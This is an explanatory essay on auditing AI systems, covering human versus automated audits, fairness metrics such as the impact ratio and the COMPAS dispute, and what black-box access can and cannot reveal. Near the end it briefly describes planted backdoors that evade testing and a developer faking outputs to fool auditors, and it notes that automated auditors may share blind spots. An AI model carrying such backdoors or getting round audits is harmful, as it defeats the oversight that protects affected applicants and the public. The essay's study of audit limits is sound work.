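# Human audits of AI systems: what they can verify about ethical compliance, and where scale defeats them

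## What an AI audit is, and three versions of the claim that people must do it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. Companies commission audits to find faults and reduce risk, regulators use them to test compliance with the law, and researchers and journalists run them on other people's products to expose harms. Since 2023 New York City has required an audit of software that helps employers decide whom to hire. In a manual audit, the traditional kind, people choose the tests, read the evidence and reach the finding, and software only handles the data. Many who write about AI ethics think people must keep doing at least part of this work. But AI systems now produce so much output that nobody can read more than a small fraction of it.

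The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the modern practice to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required company directors to give investors audited accounts. He also identifies a separate origin in social science, where an "audit study" is a kind of field experiment. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts with made-up résumés that were alike except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names.

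This double ancestry explains a disagreement about what counts as an audit. An accountant has a right to see the books, whereas a researcher who sends out fake résumés sees only who gets a call. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), follows the researcher's model and describes AI audits as rigorous probing from outside, usually without the company's cooperation. Metaxa's early example is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern, and in 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation. American's president more or less replied that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic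 Systems*, follow the accountant's model. They value outside probing but would not call it an audit, because they require formal access to the system. The wider sense seems more useful, since both activities compare a system with an expectation and report the result. Each audit should then be described with a statement of how much the auditor could see.

In an invented example, a large employer uses an AI hiring assistant to rank job applications and answer applicants' questions. The assistant handles one million exchanges a day. A software vendor built it on a language model that the vendor rents from an AI developer.

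### Evaluation, monitoring and human approval

Someone who puts a thousand test questions to the hiring assistant and scores the answers has run an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" for the test itself and "audit" for the formal process around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, adds the term "verification". This means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training. An auditor uses both evaluation and verification, then tells outsiders how far they can rely on the result.

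Monitoring means watching a system in live use, usually with software, and raising an alert when its behaviour drifts. It has no set end, so it produces no finding. Auditors increasingly want it anyway because findings go out of date. If the vendor rewrites an instruction, last month's numbers no longer describe the current product. Brundage and colleagues would vary the frequency of review with what is being audited. They suggest deep reviews of governance once or twice a year, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour.

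Auditing also differs from human approval of single decisions, known as having a human in the loop. For example, a recruiter who must click "confirm" before the assistant rejects anyone can stop that rejection. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) lists this mechanism separately from auditing. The recruiter sees one applicant at a time and doesn't report on the system as a whole. An auditor doesn't stop rejections, but can ask whether the recruiter has ever refused to confirm one.

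### Internal and third-party audits, and the three layers

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its AI system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for this approach. Outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, and only after launch, when the harm may already have happened. Insiders can look at training data and unfinished versions, and can recommend dropping the product. The paper describes internal auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and presents these qualities as strengths because they slow down teams that would otherwise rush.

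However, *AI auditing* (2024) counts an in-house check as an audit only if the auditors are adequately separate from the people who built the system, or the audit process is distinct from the engineering. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation rather than an audit. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and hold that an internal audit function, on its own, is not independent enough to reassure outsiders. This is the reason for third-party audits, which are done by an organisation that neither built nor uses the system.

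Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities at the organisation that develops the model. A model audit examines the model after initial training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines the finished product's intended function and its effects over time.

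For the hiring assistant, the governance and model audits would take place at the AI developer, and the application audit at the vendor or the employer. The model audit is harder because a general-purpose model has no particular job to be judged on. Mökander and colleagues suggest either inspecting properties that do not depend on how the model is used, such as the completeness of the training data, or testing the model on many possible uses and combining the results. The employer would learn little from either about how the assistant ranks nurses in Leeds. Mökander and colleagues also insist that the layers work only in combination. The application audit, for example, relies on continuous monitoring, which requires the developer to have a monitoring plan, and only a governance audit can establish whether it has one.

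### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the employer asks an outside auditor whether the assistant treats applicants fairly. Published audit procedures include mostly the same steps, though they name and order them differently.

The auditor first questions staff to decide which functions (the ranking, the question-answering or both) and which version of the product the audit will cover. The result is a written scope that lists what is excluded and why.

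An auditor can't apply "fairly" until someone has turned it into criteria, which are checkable statements that stand in for the principle. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen for the New York law, each of which can be marked met or unmet. Eight concern the statistics. One of these requires the company to disclose the impact ratio for each disfavoured group, which is that group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If the assistant puts forward 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. Three more criteria cover whether someone in the company is accountable for bias and has done the job, and the last three cover whether the company has assessed its risks.

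The auditor and the company then agree on access, which can range from sending test applications to reading the model's parameters and interviewing staff. The resulting contract limits every later finding.

An auditor can get evidence in two ways. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the company runs them and submits the results, and the auditor checks that the submission is true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation or by reading communication logs. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly to preserve independence, since an auditor who designs a test is badly placed to judge its rigour. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. This matters because under indirect verification the company initially decides what the auditor sees. Either way, the auditor ends up with documents and data whose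 origin they can vouch for.

Testing overlaps with it. The auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, while reviewers, who read individual outputs, go through a sample of the assistant's answers to applicants. Testing yields numbers, such as the impact ratio or the violation rate, the share of outputs that break a criterion.

Someone then has to reach a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion. To verify a criterion is to give evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that the system meets it. Finding no violation is weaker, because there may be violations where nobody looked. Even calculating an impact ratio requires judgement, such as whether "selected" should mean invited to interview or hired. Lam and colleagues describe a recruiting tool that spreads candidates over several pages, which makes recruiters far more likely to contact those on the first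 page. An auditor who has learned this from the risk assessment should question an impact ratio that ignores page position.

The report sets these out along with the scope, the reasoning and the level of confidence. Under most proposals, the company may correct factual errors in the draft. Outsiders can act on the result or dispute it.

Auditors have the least power over follow-up, the step that yields either repairs or a record that the company declined to make them. Diakopoulos stresses that audits produce information that others must use, and so do not guarantee accountability. Mökander and colleagues recall a case in which companies did act on such information. A study found that commercial gender-classification software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The providers quickly improved their models after publication, which suggests that they could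 have fixed the flaw earlier.

### Three claims in one

"People must audit AI for ethics" can mean at least three things:

- Necessity: only people can judge ethical compliance.
- Sufficiency: a competent human audit can ensure ethical compliance.
- Accountability: a person must answer for the verdict, whoever or whatever gathered the evidence.

Tahir Jamal, a finance and compliance manager, explicitly holds Necessity in *AI Audits Numbers, Not Ethics* (2025). He describes a project in Somalia that introduced mobile salary verification to remove "ghost" teachers, who existed only on the payroll. Real teachers in remote regions were sharing SIM cards so that colleagues without network coverage could withdraw their pay. The system flagged this as fraud, but staff who knew the country saw that it was how people got by. Jamal writes of such anomalies in general: "Only people can tell whether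 it signals fraud, urgency or a genuine need."

The argument behind the story is good. Ethical standards have unwritten exceptions, and recognizing one requires knowing what the conduct means to the people involved. Suppose one criterion forbids the hiring assistant from asking about health. An applicant mentions her wheelchair, and the assistant asks whether she needs a step-free entrance on the day of the interview. A checker that applies the criterion as written would record a violation, although most people would call the question considerate.

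The Somali case, however, shows only that a fixed rule failed. The main question is whether someone could have described the missing context to a better checker, or whether that kind of understanding comes only from being a person among people. Jamal thinks AI systems cannot supply it because they calculate probabilities and do not weigh intentions. His argument is about how the systems work, but an audit needs correct verdicts, and we can measure whether a given system delivers them. People's own record is also flawed. Jamal cites Amazon's retired hiring tool, which favoured men's résumés because it had learned from biased historical data, and in hiring such data are largely a record of people's past choices.

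Ethics-based auditing gives a different reason for wanting people to do the audit. Mökander and colleagues define it, in the 2021 paper, as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It covers what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires, and the organisation may choose the principles, so long as they are coherent and justifiable. They start from the idea that automation changes where ethical deliberation happens. A loan officer used to interpret a norm case by case, but now the software applies one interpretation, and any deliberation has to take place among the people who design and deploy it. The audit is meant to make the software's built-in values visible and start that deliberation. They do not say that only people can audit, but if the purpose is to get people to deliberate, even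 a flawless verdict from a machine would not achieve it.

They reject Sufficiency because ethics-based auditing, they write, cannot guarantee morally good outcomes. Few people who study audits seem to defend the claim at full strength. The 2023 paper on language models comes close when it calls external audits "required to ensure" that models are ethical, legal and technically robust. But it also states that no audit can ensure that a model is ethical in any universal sense, partly because some definitions of fairness exclude one another.

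The framework of Lam and colleagues supports a respectable argument for a narrower Sufficiency. They define criteria as observable conditions that are jointly sufficient for compliance with a given standard. A system that meets every condition complies by definition, and a trained auditor can establish each one from evidence, so a competent audit is enough to determine whether the system complies. The reasoning is valid, but its usefulness depends entirely on the standard and the evidence. Lam and colleagues themselves found the New York standard too thin. The law explicitly requires only the statistical analysis, and they added the criteria on governance and risk. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the confidence the evidence justifies. At the highest of their four grades, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two grades are not yet feasible.

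There is little direct evidence, and some of it comes from Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). He spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit with an external auditor. From the thesis as a whole, he concludes that the method has significant conceptual, technical and institutional limitations, but that it helps organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks when done properly. The positive finding deserves some caution because AstraZeneca funded the doctorate and the case study covers only one company.

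Scale is the more common objection to Sufficiency. In *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, Barry (2025) quotes Alicia Mullery of the research firm Gartner as saying that AI "can make mistakes faster than we humans can catch them". Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, concludes that people need automated auditors, meaning AI systems that test other AI systems and report what they find. He acknowledges that somebody has to audit the auditor, and that two models with similar training data may share a blind spot, so that one approves the other's mistakes. He would let people set the standards and interpret the results while software does most of the checking, with human judgement as "the final arbiter". This only partly supports Necessity. If the software decides which of a million exchanges broke a criterion, it has already made most of the ethical judgements, and people are left to judge from a summary.

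The accountability version of the claim has the most confident defenders. Barry quotes Patrizia Bertini, of the firm Euler Associates, as saying, "Accountability can't be automated." Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, argues that accountability is by definition about who will bear the consequences of a failure. A program cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. Raji and colleagues similarly write that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, so responsibility must fall on the organisations that design and deploy them.

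Skeet and Raji and colleagues mostly discuss responsibility for the AI system rather than for the audit. If the hiring assistant wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer is responsible for the rejection, while the auditor is responsible for having reported that the assistant passed. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontracted work, and they suggest that this person sign the findings. They cite research in financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results. This adds a practical argument to the one from definitions, because people check more carefully when their own name is on the findings.

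Accountability has a weakness, which is that people can sign a report they have not understood. Jamal worries that "I approved it" is giving way to "the system processed it", and a signature on a machine-written report might only disguise the change. Defenders of Accountability seldom give a figure for how much of the evidence signatories must have examined before their answerability is worth anything.

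### Why none of the three implies another

Necessity can be true while the other two claims are false. Suppose a secret jury rules on the hiring assistant's conduct, and only people can make such judgments. The jury may get it wrong, and a society may decide, as it commonly does with jurors, that nobody has to answer for the verdict.

If the impact ratio is the only criterion and the records are complete and honest, a competent person can determine whether the system meets it, and so can a spreadsheet. Anyone can redo the division, so nobody needs to vouch for the answer. In this case, only Sufficiency is true.

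Brundage and colleagues propose something close to accountability alone. They would automate audit procedures wherever feasible and do not expect today's audits to rule out every deception, but they still want a named lead auditor to take responsibility for the result.

Accepting two of the claims does not commit anyone to the third either. Jamal could be right that only people can judge and that a person must be accountable, and yet it might be that no team could ensure good conduct across a million exchanges a day. If the secret jury were perfectly accurate, Necessity and Sufficiency would hold without Accountability. If someone had to sign the spreadsheet, Sufficiency and Accountability would hold without Necessity.

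Separating the three versions matters because evidence against one may not count against another. If an automated auditor judged hard cases better than people did in a blind test, that would count against Necessity but would not affect Accountability. Evidence that every competent reviewer missed the same rare violation would count against Sufficiency, with no bearing on who should sign.

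## From an ethical principle to something an auditor can check

Companies, governments and universities have written many ethical principles for AI. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) cites a 2023 study that analysed 200 guidelines and policies. Nandi criticises the debate for concentrating on broad words such as transparency and non-discrimination and neglecting how an organisation would put them into practice. Before an auditor can test a principle, somebody has to turn it into a criterion, choose a measure, set a threshold and collect evidence, and each of these steps leaves out part of what the principle meant.

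### From "treat applicants fairly" to a number

Suppose the employer using the hiring assistant has promised to treat applicants fairly. Most applicants would take that to include relevant questions, truthful answers, a reason for a rejection and some allowance for a disability. The auditor picks one aspect of fairness and writes a criterion that the assistant must not put any group at a substantial disadvantage in reaching an interview. The audit then won't check for truthful answers or reasons for rejection unless someone writes further criteria for them.

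The impact ratio is convenient because an auditor can calculate it from counts alone. If 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women advance, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. The ratio contains no information about individual applicants, including whether they could do the job.

The auditor might borrow a threshold of 0.8 from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. The assistant fails by that standard. But a threshold can lead to opposite verdicts on nearly identical results. If 158 women had advanced, the ratio would be 0.79 and the assistant would still fail, but with 162 it would be 0.81 and the assistant would pass.

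The evidence is the employer's log of applications, including applicants' sex where they chose to disclose it. The calculation leaves out anyone who skipped that question or didn't finish the form.

A poor choice at one step can spoil the audit even if the auditor does everything else well. Nandi describes an algorithm that predicted which patients needed health support by using their health costs as a proxy for illness. People who cannot afford care have lower costs, so the algorithm could exclude severely ill patients from marginalised communities. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs might well have found them accurate.

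A criterion can also fail to capture the ethical principle behind it. *AI auditing* describes a hypothetical tool that adds interactive polls to news stories, whose provider has banned slurs and other pejorative words. In a story about a woman's death, the tool adds a poll that contains no slurs but asks readers how they think she died and offers "Who cares" as an answer. The example resembles a real case from 2023, when a Microsoft-generated poll beside a *Guardian* story invited readers to speculate about the cause of a woman's death.

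### What an impact ratio of 0.75 shows

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide which hiring practices needed a closer look. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

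The rule's future is uncertain. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools. The commission has since put rescinding the 1978 guidelines on its regulatory agenda. The National Law Review describes this as a statement of intent that does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Employers could therefore lose the threshold while the Civil Rights Act's provisions on disparate impact remain in force.

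The ratio of 0.75 means that fifty more women would have advanced if the assistant had selected them at the men's rate. The employer should be able to explain this difference in opportunity.

The ratio can't show why the selection rates differ. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, makes this criticism of New York City's mandatory bias audits, which report selection rates with no sign that anyone has controlled for features such as education. Suppose the vacancies are for nurses, and 500 of the men but only 375 of the women hold a nursing registration. If the assistant advances 40% of the registered applicants in each group and nobody else, it advances exactly 200 men and 150 women, although the ratio among registered applicants is 1.

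For nurses, that would probably satisfy most people. If the vacancies were for receptionists, the same figures would show an unfair barrier, because the assistant would be screening out women for lacking a qualification the job doesn't need. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Answering that takes knowledge of the job, which the selection log doesn't contain.

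An impact ratio of 1 can also hide unfairness. Suppose the assistant advances 200 people from each group, all of them qualified, but the first group had 250 qualified applicants and the second had 400. The impact ratio is 1, but a qualified applicant had an 80% chance of advancing in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

The result also depends on whether the auditor compares success rates or rejection rates. In the original example, the assistant rejected 80% of men and 85% of women. Comparing rejection rates gives a ratio of 0.94, which sounds harmless, while comparing success rates from the same log gives 0.75. Sample size matters too. With only 20 applicants in each group, four successes against three would also give 0.75, but chance could easily produce that gap.

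### Why a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another

An obvious improvement is to take account of who can actually do the job. This requires four quantities for each group of applicants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who can do the job.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those the assistant advances who can do the job.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of capable applicants whom the assistant rejects.
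- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of incapable applicants whom the assistant advances.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect predictor can't have equal positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) across groups when their base rates differ. Equality on all three would seem fair, because a recommendation would then mean the same whoever received it, and neither kind of mistake would fall more heavily on one group.

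The proof is short. In a group of N applicants, pN can do the job, and the assistant advances a share (1 − FNR) of them. That makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct recommendations. There are (1 − p)N incapable applicants, and the assistant advances a share FPR of them, which makes FPR × (1 − p)N mistaken recommendations. By the definition of PPV, the number of mistaken recommendations divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

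FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, the right-hand side differs between them, so the false positive rates must differ. (The exception is a PPV of 1, where the assistant never advances anyone who can't do the job.)

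Suppose an assistant screens two groups of 2,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each. In the first group, where the base rate is 50%, it advances 700 of the 1,000 capable applicants and 175 of the other 1,000, a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second, where the base rate is 20%, it advances 280 of the 400 capable applicants and 70 of the other 1,600, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Four out of five recommendations are right in both groups, but an incapable applicant in the first group is four times as likely to be advanced, so an auditor who checked only false positives would report a large disparity.

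The vendor could remove that disparity by advancing 280 incapable applicants from the second group instead of 70. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 17.5% and a false negative rate of 30%. However, only half of the second group's recommendations would be right, compared with 80% of the first group's. Recruiters would eventually notice, and would probably start to discount recommendations for the second group, including those for the 280 capable applicants.

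Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores should be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be capable, and likewise for every other score. The second is that capable people should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that incapable people should too. The three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can all hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced recruiters would face the same conflict.

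A further difficulty in hiring is that nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. An employer can estimate PPV from the later performance of the people it hires, but it could measure the false negative rate only by hiring some of the people its assistant turned down. This may be one reason auditors of hiring tools fall back on selection rates despite their faults.

### The COMPAS dispute

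The best-known quarrel over an algorithm audit was about exactly this conflict. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and judges consult the scores when deciding, for example, whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these percentages, with any score above 4 treated as "higher risk":

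| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (FNR) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased, because black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe rejected this. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's own summary of its reply, ProPublica had used statistics that ignored the different base rates, and the scale was equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica relied on the last two rows of the table and Northpointe on the PPV row, and both described their rows correctly.

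Chouldechova's relation connects the rows. It gives a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants (1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72) and 23% for white defendants (0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52). If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as black defendants, their false positive rate would still have been only 27%, because their base rate was lower. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance there as well.

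The two standards are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of black defendants with a higher-risk rating, compared with 23% of white defendants. Those figures are percentages of the defendants who had no new arrest. Among defendants with a higher-risk rating, the score was wrong more often for white defendants (about 41%) than for black defendants (about 37%).

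Both sides calculated correctly, but from a dataset with faults that neither had noticed at the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset that raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

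Both also counted arrests, although the principle concerns crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and this affects every row except the second. ProPublica itself quotes researchers who warned, about another risk score, that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician whom ProPublica consulted, said that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova illustrates the defendant's side with a simple penalty rule. If a higher-risk rating added twelve months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend (the 21-point gap in false positive rates multiplied by twelve). ProPublica's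 measure seems more relevant where a high score brings punishment, since it counts people who would be punished for offences they never commit. The case for it is weaker where a high score leads to a place on a treatment programme. Statistics can't determine which standard to use, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Later accounts often report the verdict without mentioning the dispute. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that ProPublica's audit "revealed systemic racial bias", but don't mention that COMPAS passed the test its maker preferred. An auditor of the hiring assistant should therefore name the measure in the finding, and agree on it with the employer before anyone sees the results, because someone who chooses the measure afterwards can often pick one that gives the verdict they want.

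### Auditing the process instead

Some standards avoid the choice by examining how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an engineers' association, describes how a design team can ask the people affected what they value, rank those values and turn them into product requirements. Neither sets a minimum impact ratio. The EU's AI Act, which treats hiring systems as high-risk, also relies heavily on process. Verma and colleagues list its requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs. They also note that the Act treats explainability as essential but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it.

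A company can pass a process audit and still behave badly. For example, the employer's risk committee might record the ratio of 0.75, decide that the business can tolerate it and schedule a review for next year, and a director might sign the minutes. The auditor would find an identified risk, a responsible person, a documented decision and a follow-up date, which is roughly what a management standard requires, while women continued to advance at three-quarters of the men's rate. The certificate would be accurate, but it would cover how the company makes decisions, not whether those decisions are good.

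There is also a risk that companies start to shape their work to satisfy the auditor. Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power, who studies auditing, as calling it "an active process of making things auditable". Meeting minutes and sign-offs are easier to examine than the experience of a rejected applicant, so a company under audit has reason to put its effort into producing those records.

Outcome audits have the opposite weakness. This year's ratio could be good by luck, and it is weak evidence about next year's version of the assistant. Evidence about process helps an outsider judge whether anyone would notice if the assistant got worse. The two kinds of audit complement each other, but a buyer who sees the word "audited" usually can't tell which kind took place. According to Nandi, HireVue, a company that sells hiring assessments, used a partial quotation from an audit to suggest that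 the auditor had found its products free of bias.

### Harms that leave little to audit

Criteria work best when a harm happens to an identifiable person at a recorded moment, as a rejection does. Many harms from AI systems are spread thinly over a lot of people or build up over years, and every measure described so far can miss them.

Suppose the hiring assistant gives curt, discouraging answers to questions about part-time work. The next year, 300 of the 1,000 women who would have applied don't, so the log doesn't show them as rejected. Fifteen of them would have reached an interview. Of the 700 women who do apply, 135 advance, a rate of 19.3%. If the men's rate is still 20%, the impact ratio has risen from 0.75 to 0.96. The assistant now passes the four-fifths rule, even though its answers have reduced the number of women who get interviews.

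A similar problem arises if fifty employers in a city rent the same assistant to rank job applicants. Someone it consistently ranks too low is rejected by all fifty. Fifty separate recruiters would have made different mistakes, and one might have said yes. Each employer's auditor sees a single rejection. The harm is visible only in the combined records of all fifty companies, which no auditor has a contract to examine.

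Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that a dataset with no evident bias can become unrepresentative as the population slowly changes, which makes it hard to draw an enforceable line between acceptable and unacceptable bias. Recruiters who rely on the ranking may also gradually lose the ability to judge an application without it. An annual audit would miss this loss, however good the auditors, because it compares the system with a threshold and not with the way people hired before.

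Auditors could detect some of these harms by counting the people who open the application form as well as those who submit it, and regulators could pool data across employers. But showing that the assistant caused a change requires a comparison with places that don't use it, and there may be none left as adoption spreads.

### Can ethics be reduced to criteria?

Chatham House draws the more sweeping conclusion that concepts such as fairness "cannot be codified with concrete, testable numerical metrics". It argues that people can handle grey areas and ambiguity, and that their ethical standards stop being ethical standards once somebody translates them into mathematical parameters. If that is right, an auditor who reports on whether a system meets such criteria is not reporting on whether it is ethical.

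A good reply is that nobody can demonstrate compliance with a standard that nobody can check. *AI auditing* gives the example of an insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" thanks to its AI. That promise alone commits the company to nothing specific. In the example, an auditor submits test applications, compares the quotes, and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher ones. With access to the company's systems, the auditor traces the problem to out-of-date accident data, which the company can fix. If an insurer refused all criteria because fairness is too rich a concept, it would be safe from criticism, but its customers would be no better off.

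The objection seems right that an assistant can meet every criterion and still be unfair, as the examples with perfect ratios show. But it seems wrong about failure, because an unexplained failure is a reason to investigate even if fairness involves much that the criterion leaves out. Chatham House takes a similar view, saying that the limits of audits are a reason to qualify claims about them rather than to abandon them.

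The objection also overlooks that a criterion can be checkable without being numerical. An auditor could ask a panel to read a sample of the assistant's answers and judge whether a reasonable applicant would find them respectful. Courts have applied standards of reasonableness for centuries without putting a number on them. A criterion like this keeps human judgement in the audit and handles grey areas better than a numerical one, but the finding is only as good as the panel, whose members may disagree, and somebody has to do the reading.

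No check the auditor chooses will cover the whole principle. The report on the hiring assistant could at least list the unchecked parts next to the impact ratio, so that readers know, for instance, that nobody checked whether rejected applicants got a truthful reason.

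## What an auditor can see inside an opaque system

Which criteria an auditor can check depends on the access that the companies behind the system grant. For the hiring assistant, that might be a login, the language model itself, or the vendor's files and a few days with its engineers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls these black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. At the time, outside auditors of leading models had mostly worked with black-box access, which the paper considers too little for a rigorous audit. Later experiments suggest that whether black-box access is enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

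### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can send the system any input and see the output, but not how the system produced it. This is enough to measure an impact ratio, because the auditor can submit a few thousand made-up applications and count who advances. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and point out that AI systems suit this method because an auditor can easily query them repeatedly. Repeated queries would be harder with a human recruiter, who would notice the same résumé arriving a thousand times.

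Access to a system's internals adds little when an auditor is measuring the gap between its average predictions for two groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained other networks, called probes, to estimate each gap. For the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals generally cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more of them. That explanation should hold beyond these toy classifiers, which had only five input features.

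An auditor's test inputs have to be realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models consistently favoured black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. An auditor who left out those details would have calculated a correct ratio, but for conditions that real applicants don't face.

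Black-box testing is much worse at showing that a fault is absent than at showing that one is present. An application form with thirty yes-or-no questions can be filled in over a billion ways, and testing them all at a million a day would take almost three years. Real applications also contain free text. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted flaws will escape any efficient test.

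The auditor also cannot tell which part of the system produced an output. If the assistant never insults applicants, the model may not generate insults, or a filter may be deleting them. In the second case, applicants may start to see insults when the vendor replaces the filter.

The outputs might not be genuine. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. A probe then had to pick out the manipulated response from a pair in which the other was honest. Given only the yes-or-no predictions, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Given the raw scores and all the hidden layers as well, it was right roughly 69% of the time on average. In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct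 access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Such testing seems reasonable for measuring a gap between groups, but not for catching a company that fakes the outputs.

### Why a neural network is harder to read than code or accounts

Suppose an older ranking program deducts ten points for a career gap of more than six months. An auditor who finds that rule in the code can often discover who wrote it and when. Financial accounts are similar because each entry has a date, an amount and usually a receipt.

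A language model has no line of code that an auditor could read to find its rule for scoring job applications. It consists of billions of parameters, which are numbers that training has gradually adjusted to improve the output. When an application arrives, the model converts the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are called activations. If the model marks people down for career gaps, that results from the combined effect of a vast number of parameters, many of which also help it handle grammar and dates. An auditor given every parameter still wouldn't know the rule, and the developer probably wouldn't either. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of the company's interpretability researchers, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

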